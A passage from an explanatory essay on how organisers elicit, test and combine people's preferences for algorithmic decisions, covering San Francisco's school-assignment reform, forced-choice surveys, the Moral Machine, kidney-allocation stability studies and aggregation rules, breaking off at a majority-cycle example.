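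As alternatives, Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes, comment on the algorithm's settings, or deliberate in public. Commenting on the settings might have changed little. According to Robertson and Salehi, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, simulated a proposal to give local children priority over children from underserved areas, and his results helped persuade policymakers to reject it. But San Francisco Public Press' *school board stalls on effort to address racial isolation* reports that he found only a slight rise in racial isolation, because the change would affect a few dozen pupils. One board member gave the simulation little weight because it assumed that parents would keep choosing as before. If Kasman was roughly right, families could have had full control over the order of priorities and the schools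 would still have been much the same.

### The search for a replacement

In December 2018 the board voted unanimously to develop a new system that would be more predictable, give better access to neighbourhood schools and promote integration. The old system would continue in the meantime (SFUSD, 2018). Two years later the board adopted a plan under which parents would rank only the schools in the zone where they lived (KALW, *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy*, 2020). The plan never took effect. Maxwell (2026), in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*, attributes the delay to the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits.

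In autumn 2026 the district surveyed 2,725 families and the board considered three options:

| Option | Guaranteed place | Where else families could apply | Support in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At one of a small group of nearby schools | Not reported | Not reported; the board dropped it before the vote |
| B | At the neighbourhood school, for families who apply on time | Any school in the city | 71% |
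| C | At the neighbourhood school, even for late applicants | Citywide programmes only, such as language immersion | 48% |

The two percentages add up to 119, so at least 19% of families supported both B and C. Letting people support both options, or neither, reveals more than asking them to compare the two. Here it showed that most families would accept B and fewer than half would accept C. On 13 October the board voted 5–2 for the plan that matches option C. KQED's *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote* (2026) notes that this went against broad support among parents for citywide choice. The superintendent, Maria Su, argued that neighbourhood schools were needed to raise quality across the city.

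The introduction to the survey, SFUSD's *School Reorganization* (2026), stated that no boundaries had been drawn, so families judged option C without knowing which school it would guarantee them. The board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system would start with the 2028–29 school year. SFUSD (2026) also promises investment in every neighbourhood's schools, beginning with the most underserved. That promise comes closest to what the parents' council had asked for, but it is separate from the assignment rule. Alida Fisher, one of the two board members who voted against the plan, had said that no system would succeed unless the district dealt with resources. *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that parents expect to dislike the replacement even more.

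A different algorithm could have made the schools more diverse. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study by Lo and colleagues, who had worked with the district since 2019. They simulated several policies and found that none did best on everything. Zones with reserved seats would reduce the concentration of minority pupils in high-poverty schools and keep children near home, but give families less choice. Citywide choice with reserved seats and a priority for distance could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict where their children would go. However, all of these policies redistribute places in existing schools, so none would give the parents' council what it wanted.

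### What forced answers leave out

The difficulty also has a mathematical form. In the model that WeBuildAI used for food donations, the chance that a person chooses A over B is Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)), where μ is an option's average score. Adding the same number c to both scores changes nothing:

(μ(A) + c) − (μ(B) + c) = μ(A) − μ(B)

Each answer to a pairwise comparison depends only on the difference between the two options' scores, so two excellent options produce the same answers as two terrible ones if the gap between them is the same. Asking more people or using more pairs doesn't distinguish the two cases. Complete rankings have the same limitation, since raising or lowering every score equally leaves the order unchanged.

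Suppose 100 people have to choose between two policies, and 55 choose A and 45 choose B. An organiser could truthfully announce that a majority prefers A. Now suppose the same people can also answer "neither", and 20 choose A, 15 choose B and 65 choose neither. Policy A is still ahead of B, but 80 of the 100 people did not choose it.

Analysts can use the "neither" answer as the missing reference point by fixing its score at zero. A positive score for A then means that people tend to prefer A to having neither option, and a negative score means the opposite. The next table uses the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney exchange study, extended to three answers. Each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^μ, where μ is its score, so "neither" counts as e⁰, or 1.

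| Score of A | Score of B | Forced choice, A to B | With "neither" allowed: A, B, neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.0 | 55 to 45 | 52, 42, 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 55 to 45 | 38, 31, 31 |
| −1.2 | −1.4 | 55 to 45 | 19, 16, 65 |

All three rows fit the forced answers equally well. The last row is also close to the second set of invented counts. The model assumes that offering "neither" takes people from A and B in proportion to each policy's popularity, which may not be true of real respondents. If most people who disliked both policies had leaned towards B, the forced question would have made A and B look closer in popularity than they were among people willing to accept one of them.

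An organiser who has to pick the best of a fixed set needs only the differences in value between the options. Forced comparisons can recover those differences, as well as the ratios between weights, but they cannot show whether the best option is good enough to adopt.

### Cars that had to choose

The best-known study to use forced moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 unavoidable accidents and chose whether the car should stay on course, killing one set of victims, or swerve, killing another. The accidents differed in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

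Because the website varied the characters at random, the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic changed a character's chance of survival. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors also favoured women, fitter people and people of higher status. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Visitors were volunteers, many of them young, male and college-educated, so the figures do not represent the populations of their countries. Other researchers still used the answers later to build a voting rule for cars.

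The website gave no way to answer that a car should ignore a person's age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, added that option, and participants overwhelmingly chose equal treatment for age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent desire for unequal treatment came from the format of the original question.

Both results could be correct. A person may think that a car should save the child if it has to discriminate by age, but that it should not discriminate at all. The first view is a poor guide to policy when it is possible to act on the second, and a car manufacturer can do so by leaving age out of the program. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected distinctions based on personal features.

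However, Bigman and Gray's format may have its own bias. The third answer, "treat them equally", is respectable and easy to give in a survey, whereas visitors to the website had to look at particular victims. It is also an incomplete instruction, because a car that ignores age still needs a rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or saving the larger group. The answer removes some factors from the objective function but leaves the others to be settled.

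### Why people refuse to choose

If 20 people choose policy A, 15 choose policy B and 65 answer "neither", an analyst might treat the 65 as undecided and split them evenly. A would then have 52.5 and B 47.5, which would look like a near tie between two popular policies. Whether the split is sensible depends on why people rejected both.

| Reason for refusing | Example | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
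| Both options are bad | Neither school within reach is good enough | Look for better options |
| The options are tied | Two pantries seem equally deserving | Pick either, or take turns |
| The person will not trade one value for another | Drinking habits should never affect who gets a kidney | Remove the factor or set a limit |
| The person objects to the exercise | The district should not be closing schools at all | Discuss the decision itself |
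| The question leaves out something essential | It depends on how well the kidney travels | Add the information or ask differently |

Organisers can partly tell these reasons apart by changing the options. Someone who sees a tie will choose as soon as one option improves slightly. Someone who thinks both are bad will keep refusing until one becomes good enough. A person who refuses to weigh drinking habits will keep refusing however much healthier one patient becomes, but will choose if both patients have the same drinking habits. A person who rejects the whole exercise will probably refuse every pair or leave.

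San Francisco's 2024 survey on school closures provoked objections of this last kind. Ed Parillon, a member of a district advisory committee, told Mission Local that the survey was "essentially manufacturing consent for closing schools". He had also warned that measures of a school's excellence mostly reflect family income. Changing the weights would not have resolved his objections. The district's earlier consultation had found that many African American and Latino families distrusted its motives for redesigning school assignment, and such families might reasonably avoid a survey.

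*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2021) expresses several reasons for indecision mathematically. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and some could also answer "flip a coin". Each model scores both patients and the coin flip, adds random noise to the scores, and predicts that people choose the option with the highest score. The models differ in what raises the coin flip's score. In one, it rises as the patients' scores get closer. In another, it rises when both patients seem undesirable. In others, it rises when each patient has a different advantage, such as one being much younger and the other drinking much less.

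Models of why people decline to choose can make opposite predictions. If a participant scores two patients at −2 and −1, a model in which people flip a coin when the scores are close may predict a clear choice of the second patient, while a model in which they flip a coin when both options are undesirable predicts a coin flip. McElfresh and colleagues fitted the models to each participant's answers and found that no single model was best for everyone, so treating every refusal as a tie would misrepresent some people. But a coin flip is also a fair way to choose between patients with equal claims, and some participants may have firmly preferred it for that reason. The coin-flip option also gives people no way to object to the survey itself.

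### What the remedies cost

Allowing people to answer "neither" is the simplest remedy, but it produces fewer comparisons. If 65% of people choose it, an organiser needs about 286 respondents to obtain 100 choices between A and B. A "neither" option also gives tired respondents an easy way to avoid a hard question. Organisers can avoid both problems by first asking people to choose between A and B, then asking whether they would accept the option they chose. This yields a comparison from everyone and still records who finds both options unacceptable, but it adds a second question each time.

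Survey designers have to specify what happens if "neither" wins. The current policy might continue, a computer might draw lots, or nobody might get the service. If respondents imagine different consequences, their answers have no common baseline.

Minimum acceptable levels let people express demands that weights cannot, such as a delivery to every pantry at least once a fortnight. But the minimums may be impossible to meet together. A service with 40 pantries and 30 suitable donations a fortnight cannot meet that demand. People can also set a minimum without knowing what must be given up to meet it, or set it high on purpose so that it works as a veto. Organisers would need to show participants what each minimum rules out and let them revise it.

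Free-text comments are the best way to discover a reason that nobody anticipated. In the 2022 kidney exercise, they showed that participants could not hold all else equal. But someone has to read and classify the comments, and confident writers have an advantage. A comment has no effect on the formula until an analyst turns it into a factor, a limit or a new option.

### Building options from stated values

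A more ambitious remedy is to ask what people value before drawing up the options. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* for the energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which aims to eliminate its emissions by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, representatives of students and staff, and a member of a climate initiative. They derived 11 measurable objectives from the interviews, such as running costs, land use, exposure to energy prices and the number of lorries crossing the campus.

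A computer model then found the cheapest system that would meet the university's needs. If its cost is f*, the researchers next searched for very different systems x that cost only slightly more:

cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × f*, with ε between 1% and 30%

Within this limit, Bergup and colleagues set the model to use as much or as little as possible of selected groups of technologies. Modellers usually group technologies by technical similarity. The team also grouped them by their effect on an objective, for example into those that use the most land per unit of energy and those that use the least. The search produced 691 systems. Compared with the usual grouping, grouping by effect considerably widened the range of results on four objectives, including investment costs and campus space, but widened it little on most others.

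In a second round of interviews, 11 stakeholders (counting two people who answered together as one) gave weights by the swing method. One declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long professional experience made it hard to give general answers about those measures. Most also rejected the idea that good performance on one objective could fully make up for bad performance on another, which is exactly what a weighted sum assumes. The researchers therefore used a more flexible formula:

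V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Here the v's are an option's scores from 0 to 1 and the w's are the weights. When γ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of γ penalise low scores more heavily. The researchers set γ at 0.2. In an invented example, one system scores 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on the environment, and another scores 0.45 on both. With equal weights, the weighted sum favours the first by 0.50 to 0.45. With γ at 0.2, the second wins by 0.45 to 0.34. The formula acts as a softer kind of minimum, because a poor score sharply lowers an option's overall score without excluding it.

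Bergup and colleagues ranked all 691 systems for each stakeholder. The cheapest system ranked between 50th and 200th, so a planner who presented only that one would have missed many that suited people better. No system was in everyone's top 10%, but the top systems all made full use of deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the university's data centre. The disagreements were mostly about whether to meet the remaining demand with electricity or biomass. This is a much better starting point for negotiation than 11 conflicting sets of weights.

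The researchers describe the top-ranked systems as showing what stakeholders consider acceptable. The study does not quite establish this, because even a ranking of 691 options doesn't show where acceptable systems end and unacceptable ones begin. Someone might have accepted the system they ranked 200th, or rejected even the first. The researchers could have found out by showing people a few of the systems and asking whether they would accept them.

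The list of options was still incomplete. Stakeholders had suggested storing heat and recovering it from a nearby wastewater plant, but the researchers had no cost data for either. Several people wanted a technically reliable supply, which the model could not represent. A similar project for schools would face a larger version of this problem. A model would have to change budgets, staffing and the location of programmes, as well as the assignment of children, to produce a plan with a good school in every neighbourhood. San Francisco's staff ran into this limit in 2026, when they presented four possible directions to the board and said that none would work unless the district moved some of its language and citywide programmes.

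### When scarcity forces a choice

Organisers can reply that people's objections do not increase the supply of a scarce good. If a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients, somebody has to choose, and refusing until the kidney spoils would be worse for everyone. A dispatcher with a van full of lettuce faces a similar choice. In such cases the options are fixed and only the differences between them matter, so a forced comparison is appropriate. Respondents may still object to the grounds for choosing. A hospital can allocate the kidney by drawing lots, or without considering how much a patient used to drink, so a survey should allow for those answers.

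The reply is weaker when there is time to change the options. Tonight's supply of kidneys is fixed, but next year's depends partly on how the system treats living donors. In San Francisco, the board voted in 2026 on a system for 2028. The city had enough school places overall but too few at schools that parents trust. Maxwell notes that some schools have far more kindergarten applicants than places, while others can hardly fill one class. The district's spending affects how many places there are at trusted schools, but asking parents to rank the existing schools treats that number as fixed.

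Refusing also has drawbacks, and they affect some people more than others. After the board rejected the lottery in 2018, the district failed to replace it, and the lottery will have run for almost another ten years by the time a new system can start. People who are comfortable with a current policy can keep it by rejecting every alternative, while those it serves worst have to wait. Organisers can reduce this advantage by listing the current policy and its consequences alongside the other options, so that people judge them all on the same terms. If most people still reject everything and a decision cannot wait, officials may have to adopt the least unpopular option. In the invented survey that would be policy A, but officials could not honestly cite the 55 forced votes as consent, because only 20 people chose A freely.

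## Testing whether preferences are stable and the model fits

Someone who accepts the options and answers every question may still answer differently next week. Even if their answers stay the same, the computed weights can misrepresent them, because people sometimes decide by rules that a weighted sum cannot express. Organisers have to tell these problems apart, because asking more questions reduces the effect of random changes in answers but does not fix a formula that cannot represent how the person decides.

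### Preferences that people construct while answering

Surveys usually assume that people already hold the preferences they report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a result that is hard to reconcile with this assumption. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Participants compare a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize to one with a low chance of a large prize. In an invented example, the safer bet might pay $10 nine times out of ten and the riskier one $90 one time in ten, so each pays $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked how much money each bet is worth to them, put the higher price on the riskier one. Economists call this a preference reversal.

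A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic and others concluded that people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one while answering, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review this research and give another example, in which people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. They argue that people are especially likely to construct preferences when a question is unfamiliar and involves values. Kidney allocation is such a question for most survey participants, since few have ever had to decide who should get a kidney.

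Reversals are weaker evidence against stable preferences than they seem, because noise alone can produce them. Suppose that everyone in a group slightly prefers the safer bet. They choose it 80% of the time, but naming prices is harder, so they make more mistakes and price it higher only 60% of the time. A researcher would see a gap of 20 percentage points, even though both figures are above half, as a stable preference for the safer bet requires. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of them, even under their strongest assumptions about noise.

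A further analysis used richer data, in which the same people had both chosen between options and named values for them. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of results, assuming that preferences and noise follow a normal distribution. People looked more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets, and more cautious when naming values in the other half. The format of a question probably affects the answers, but because the direction of the effect varies, organisers cannot remove it with a standard correction.

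### The same patients, ten times

The simplest test of stability is to repeat a question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and analysed the answers of the 19 and 52 who completed at least 300 questions. Each session had 60 questions, most of them about new pairs of patients, but six pairs came back in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts about them to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

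Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times has a stability of 80%, but two of those ten answers picked at random would differ 36% of the time (16 of 45 combinations). With two options, stability cannot fall below 50%. A person who tossed a coin every time would average about 62% over ten answers, because one option usually comes out ahead by chance.

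In Study Two the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they would be able to work. The results for the repeated pairs were:

| Repeated pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| First controversial pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
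| Second controversial pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Third controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones. In Study One, the rate was 10% for the only pair that proved controversial. The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10% to 18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

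Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the most evenly divided pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. Stability was lowest when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own weights. Random utility models predict this pattern, because a small difference in scores makes the choice nearly random.

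But close calls are also the most informative questions. Almost any set of weights predicts the same answer to an easy question, so analysts need the hard ones to learn how much a person values each factor. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people answer these hard questions least reliably.

They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all pairs of patients. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%, only slightly less. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person arises because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. To find out how much, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models of the same simulated participant from different sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs. If real people's judgments are about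 as easy to fit as that rule, limited data explain about 12 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement, and changes in the participants explain the other 8.

### Unstable people are harder to predict

A larger study had similar results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, about two days apart. The patients in this study differed in eight ways, including their past crimes and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and least often when nearly all the factors favoured the same patient. The figures cover only people who kept returning, so they may understate how often the full group would have changed their answers.

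To measure model stability, the researchers trained one model on each session and counted how often two models of the same person agreed on 10,000 random pairs. They then corrected for luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Sessions further apart produced less similar models, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

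Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people who scored low on both measures of stability with the 147 who scored high on both. When each person had their own model, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. With a single language model, GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but it was less accurate for every group.

Part of the gap is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time, no model can predict their answers to it correctly more often than that. But noise alone would keep the error rate constant over time. In the unstable group, for three of the four training sessions, predictions generally got worse as more questions separated the test data from the training data. This suggests that some people were changing how they decided.

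Adding information about whose preferences are unstable does not help a model much. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of stability to models of a whole group, using kidney surveys from the same research group at Duke University. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every test. This is understandable, since knowing that someone wavers does not reveal which patient they will choose.

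### What wavering does to a group result

An organiser who needs only a group decision may hope that individual wavering averages out. Suppose that a share p of people would usually choose A, and that everyone departs from their usual answer with probability e. The share choosing A in the survey is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

If the share of people who prefer A (p) is 60% and the chance that someone gives the opposite answer by mistake (e) is 15%, the survey shows 57% for A. A's lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, but A still wins, and would do so for any e below 50% if enough people answered. Organisers who have estimated e from repeated questions can recover p from the survey result: (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.60. However, they need about twice as many respondents to detect the smaller lead with the same confidence, since 1 / 0.7² is about 2.

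This defence fails if people waver more in one direction than the other. Suppose 60% of people usually choose A but choose B 25% of the time, while the other 40% usually choose B but choose A 5% of the time. A's support is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 47%, and B wins.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings collected for this kind of training. In one dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

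Part of this link could be mechanical, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filtered verdicts are also not necessarily the right ones. A person may waver because they see merit in both sides, and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves the resulting AI systems. They found no personal characteristics that predicted inconsistency well, so organisers cannot avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

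Even a slight imbalance in who wavers can change a close result. In the most evenly divided pair in the ten-session study, patient A got 52.9% of the choices. If people wavered equally in both directions, correcting for this raises A's support to about 54%. But A's original lead was only about three people out of 52, and a small imbalance could have created it.

Averaging offers no protection when a model represents one person, such as a doctor using software trained on their own past judgments. It offers little when a few people hold much of the vote. In WeBuildAI, three employees had 46% of the votes, and some participants' answers shifted during the project.

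### Noise, learning and changes of mind

A stability score also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose three people each choose A seven times and B three times. All three score 70%, even if they gave their answers in different orders.

| What happened | Answers in order | What should probably count |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A A B A A B A A B A | A, as a weak preference |
| Learning | B A B A B A A A A A | A, as a settled preference |
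| Change of mind | A A A A A A A B B B | B, if the person stands by it |

If the third person's three B answers had come in random order among the others, all three would have come last only once in 120 times, so a change of mind is the more likely explanation. Treating the person's most frequent answer as their preference would hold them to a view they have given up.

People can change their minds within minutes. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. While explaining their reasons, four of them changed their view on whether a factor mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not count, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. In a survey without explanations, this would look like an inconsistency.

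Choices alone often cannot show why a person's way of choosing has changed. In the 404-person study, many participants with stable answers relied increasingly on their most important factor as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two interpretations. Participants may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers should count. Or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the earlier answers, given while they were still considering all the information, are the better guide.

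When a person's answers differ, neither the latest nor the most frequent is always the better one to use. Using the latest answer respects the person's right to change their mind, but it may come from the end of a long session. Using the most frequent answer reduces the effect of moods, but it can give old views more weight than new ones. It is better to show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. If they can explain the change, the new answer should count. If they cannot choose, analysts should record a weak preference or a tie.

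Some people change their answers for no reason. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Organisers can only drop a question like that. Participants who see two kidney patients as equally deserving might also choose one today and the other tomorrow, which is consistent with seeing a tie. But the result matters to the patients, and a deliberate lottery would treat them more fairly than a choice that depends on a participant's mood.

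### When the formula has the wrong shape

Even when a person's preferences are stable, a model can assign them the wrong weights. Ten of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or otherwise changed a factor before weighing it. One counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two children do. Some thought waiting time became important only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. For others, children counted more if the patient was young, so the weight of one factor depended on another.

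Suppose someone ignores waiting time until it reaches five years. They see no difference between a patient who has waited one year and one who has waited four, but a large difference between four years and seven. A weighted sum has to treat these gaps as equal because both are three years. The fitted weight will therefore be too high for the first pair and too low for the second, however many questions the person answers. An analyst who knows about the threshold can easily fix this by replacing the number of years with a yes-or-no factor for having waited at least five.

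Other rules are harder to accommodate. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered dependents only when the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of five years or less, and apply the rule to three invented patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X and Y would gain a similar number of years, so X wins on dependents. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z would gain eight years more than X, so Z beats X. No scoring formula can reproduce these choices, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. The person would still pass a test of stability if they gave the same three answers every time. But the rule can't pick a winner when all three patients need the same kidney, so the person might want to revise it after seeing this problem.

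Weighted sums can still be useful despite these examples. Most of the people interviewed thought that weighing factors described their own reasoning well, though they could not give exact weights. In the heart transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues tested whether language models, which are not limited to a weighted sum, could predict people's choices better. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and each answered ten extra questions. The fitted weights correctly predicted 82.3% of these extra answers. The best of three language models, given the earlier answers, the explanations and the fitted weights, predicted 79.2%. Without the fitted weights, the language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%.

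The best language model trailed the weights by only four answers out of 130, too small a gap to establish that the weights are better. But if thresholds and exceptions had mattered much, the explanations should have given the language models an advantage, and none appeared. Two of the three models were small, and larger ones might do better. The heart study also asked about national totals, where thresholds may matter less than for individual patients.

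Across all 26 participants, the weighted sum got 24% of the extra questions wrong, but in nearly two-thirds of those cases it had scored the two options within 0.1 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Wavering would produce errors like these, near a tie. If the errors had mostly involved large differences in score, or one particular factor, a missing threshold would be the more likely cause.

### Adaptive questions and early mistakes

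Adaptive questioning makes both faults more dangerous, because each question depends on the answers before it. In the pantry example, suppose a volunteer's true weight on need is 0.6 and the first of five questions tests whether it is above 0.5. If the volunteer answers wrongly by mistake, a program that treats every answer as correct discards all the values above 0.5. Four correct answers afterwards can only narrow its estimate to a range just below 0.5. With a 15% chance of a mistake on each question, the chance of at least one mistake in five is 56%.

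Practical programs allow for some error, but they still tend to ask about close calls, which people answer least consistently. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated the consequences in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They created artificial participants with known preferences, asked each up to 50 questions, and compared two adaptive methods of choosing the questions with random selection.

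| What went wrong | How the adaptive methods compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences changed completely, with 5 factors | The better method was ahead again within 20 questions of the change |
| Preferences changed completely, with 10 factors | Both did about as well or worse |
| Answers were noisy, but the weights were fixed | The better method kept its advantage |
| The weights themselves varied from question to question | The advantage mostly disappeared |
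| People used if-then rules or factors missing from the model | The advantage shrank or disappeared |

After preferences changed, the adaptive methods still chose questions to suit the old preferences. Random questions do not depend on earlier answers, so they keep covering the whole range.

These simulations show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In Johnston and colleagues' COVID-19 study, which involved real people, adaptive questions still did better than random ones. The choice of method also matters. Zilberstein and colleagues rejected a rival method that needed about as few questions as their own, partly because it was more sensitive to mistakes. In their simulations with noisy answers, their method had 30% less error. Organisers can use adaptive questions fairly safely if they mix in some random ones, which also show whether the early answers have misled the program.

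### A protocol for testing the answers

In the 404-person study, a session of 60 comparisons took about 22 minutes. Organisers could test both stability and fit with two such sessions and a conversation between them:

1. In the first session, show six pairs twice, with the patients and the facts in a different order. Choose some close pairs and some at random. Two showings are enough to estimate how much the group wavers, but not to judge one person, since even someone tossing a coin would give the same answer twice half the time. To test the wording as well, describe one pair in two equivalent ways, such as by survival and by mortality.

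2. Use 38 other comparisons to fit the model, and set aside ten random ones to test it. A model that is right 80% of the time could easily predict anywhere from six to all ten of one person's answers, so pool the results. Twenty participants provide 200 test questions.

3. Compare the model's accuracy with people's agreement with themselves. If they give the same answer to 76% of the repeated pairs, and all waver equally, each person gives their usual answer about 86% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76). A model that predicts 84% of answers to equally difficult questions then has almost nothing left to explain. One that predicts 70% has too little data or the wrong shape. Look for a pattern in its errors, and try adding a threshold or a missing factor.

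4. Show each person their model, some cases in which it disagrees with them, and any repeated pair on which they contradicted themselves. Ask what they would change and why. People may approve whatever a computer presents, so organisers could also show them another participant's model, unlabelled, and see whether they recognise their own. Their descriptions of their own reasoning are not a perfect standard either. In the 404-person study, the people with the most stable answers tended to report using more factors than their choices revealed.

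5. Hold the second session at least two weeks later, with the same six pairs and new ones for the rest. The new pairs test whether the first model still predicts the person's answers. A longer gap is better for a policy that will last for years, since the kidney studies covered two weeks at most. Many people will drop out, so pay them to return, and check whether those who leave had answered differently.

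6. Compute the recommended policy from each session's answers, and again without the least consistent people. Report all the results. Quietly removing people who waver would change whose values count, as the harm ratings showed. If every version recommends the same policy, the wavering makes no difference to this decision. If the versions disagree, treat the leading policies as close to a tie, and tell participants which of their answers would decide between them.

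## Combining many people's answers into one rule

Organisers who trust the weights they have inferred for each person still need to combine them into a single rule for the algorithm to follow. The method they choose can decide the outcome when people disagree, though almost any method will give the same result when people broadly agree.

### One disagreement, three rules

Suppose two groups of equal size are choosing between three policies for a service with two goals. The first group gives goal 1 a weight of 0.9 and goal 2 a weight of 0.1, and the second group reverses these weights. Policy X scores 10 on goal 1 and 0 on goal 2, policy Y scores 0 and 10, and policy Z scores 4 on both.

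| | X | Y | Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group's score | 9 | 1 | 4 | X, then Z, then Y |
| Second group's score | 1 | 9 | 4 | Y, then Z, then X |
| Score with the average weights, 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | X and Y tie |
| Borda points, one ballot per group | 2 | 2 | 2 | All three tie |
| Score for the worse-off group | 1 | 1 | 4 | Z wins |

Averaging the weights treats a point as equally valuable whichever group gains it, so Z loses, having the lower total. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, ignores how far apart the options are. It would produce a three-way tie whether Z scored 8 on both goals, so that both groups liked it almost as much as their favourite, or 2, so that both found it nearly as bad as their last choice.

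The rule that protects the worse-off group picks Z however large each group is. If the first group had 99 of the 100 members, their scores would drop from 9 to 4 so that one person's score could rise from 1 to 4. Both this rule and averaging also assume that a score of 4 means the same to both groups, which nobody can check directly. Choosing among the three rules is therefore a value judgement that the participants' weights do not settle.

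The right choice may also depend on how often the decision recurs. If the service alternated between X and Y every week, each group would average 5, which is better for both than Z every week. The case for Z is strongest when the decision happens only once, or when a later 9 cannot make up for an earlier 1, as with a patient who dies waiting for an organ.

### Majority cycles and two theorems

Majority voting has a different problem. Suppose three people rank three policies: one favours the most urgent patients (U), one favours those likely to survive longest (S) and one favours those who have waited longest (W).

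| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | S | W |
| 2 | S | W | U |
| 3 | W | U | S |

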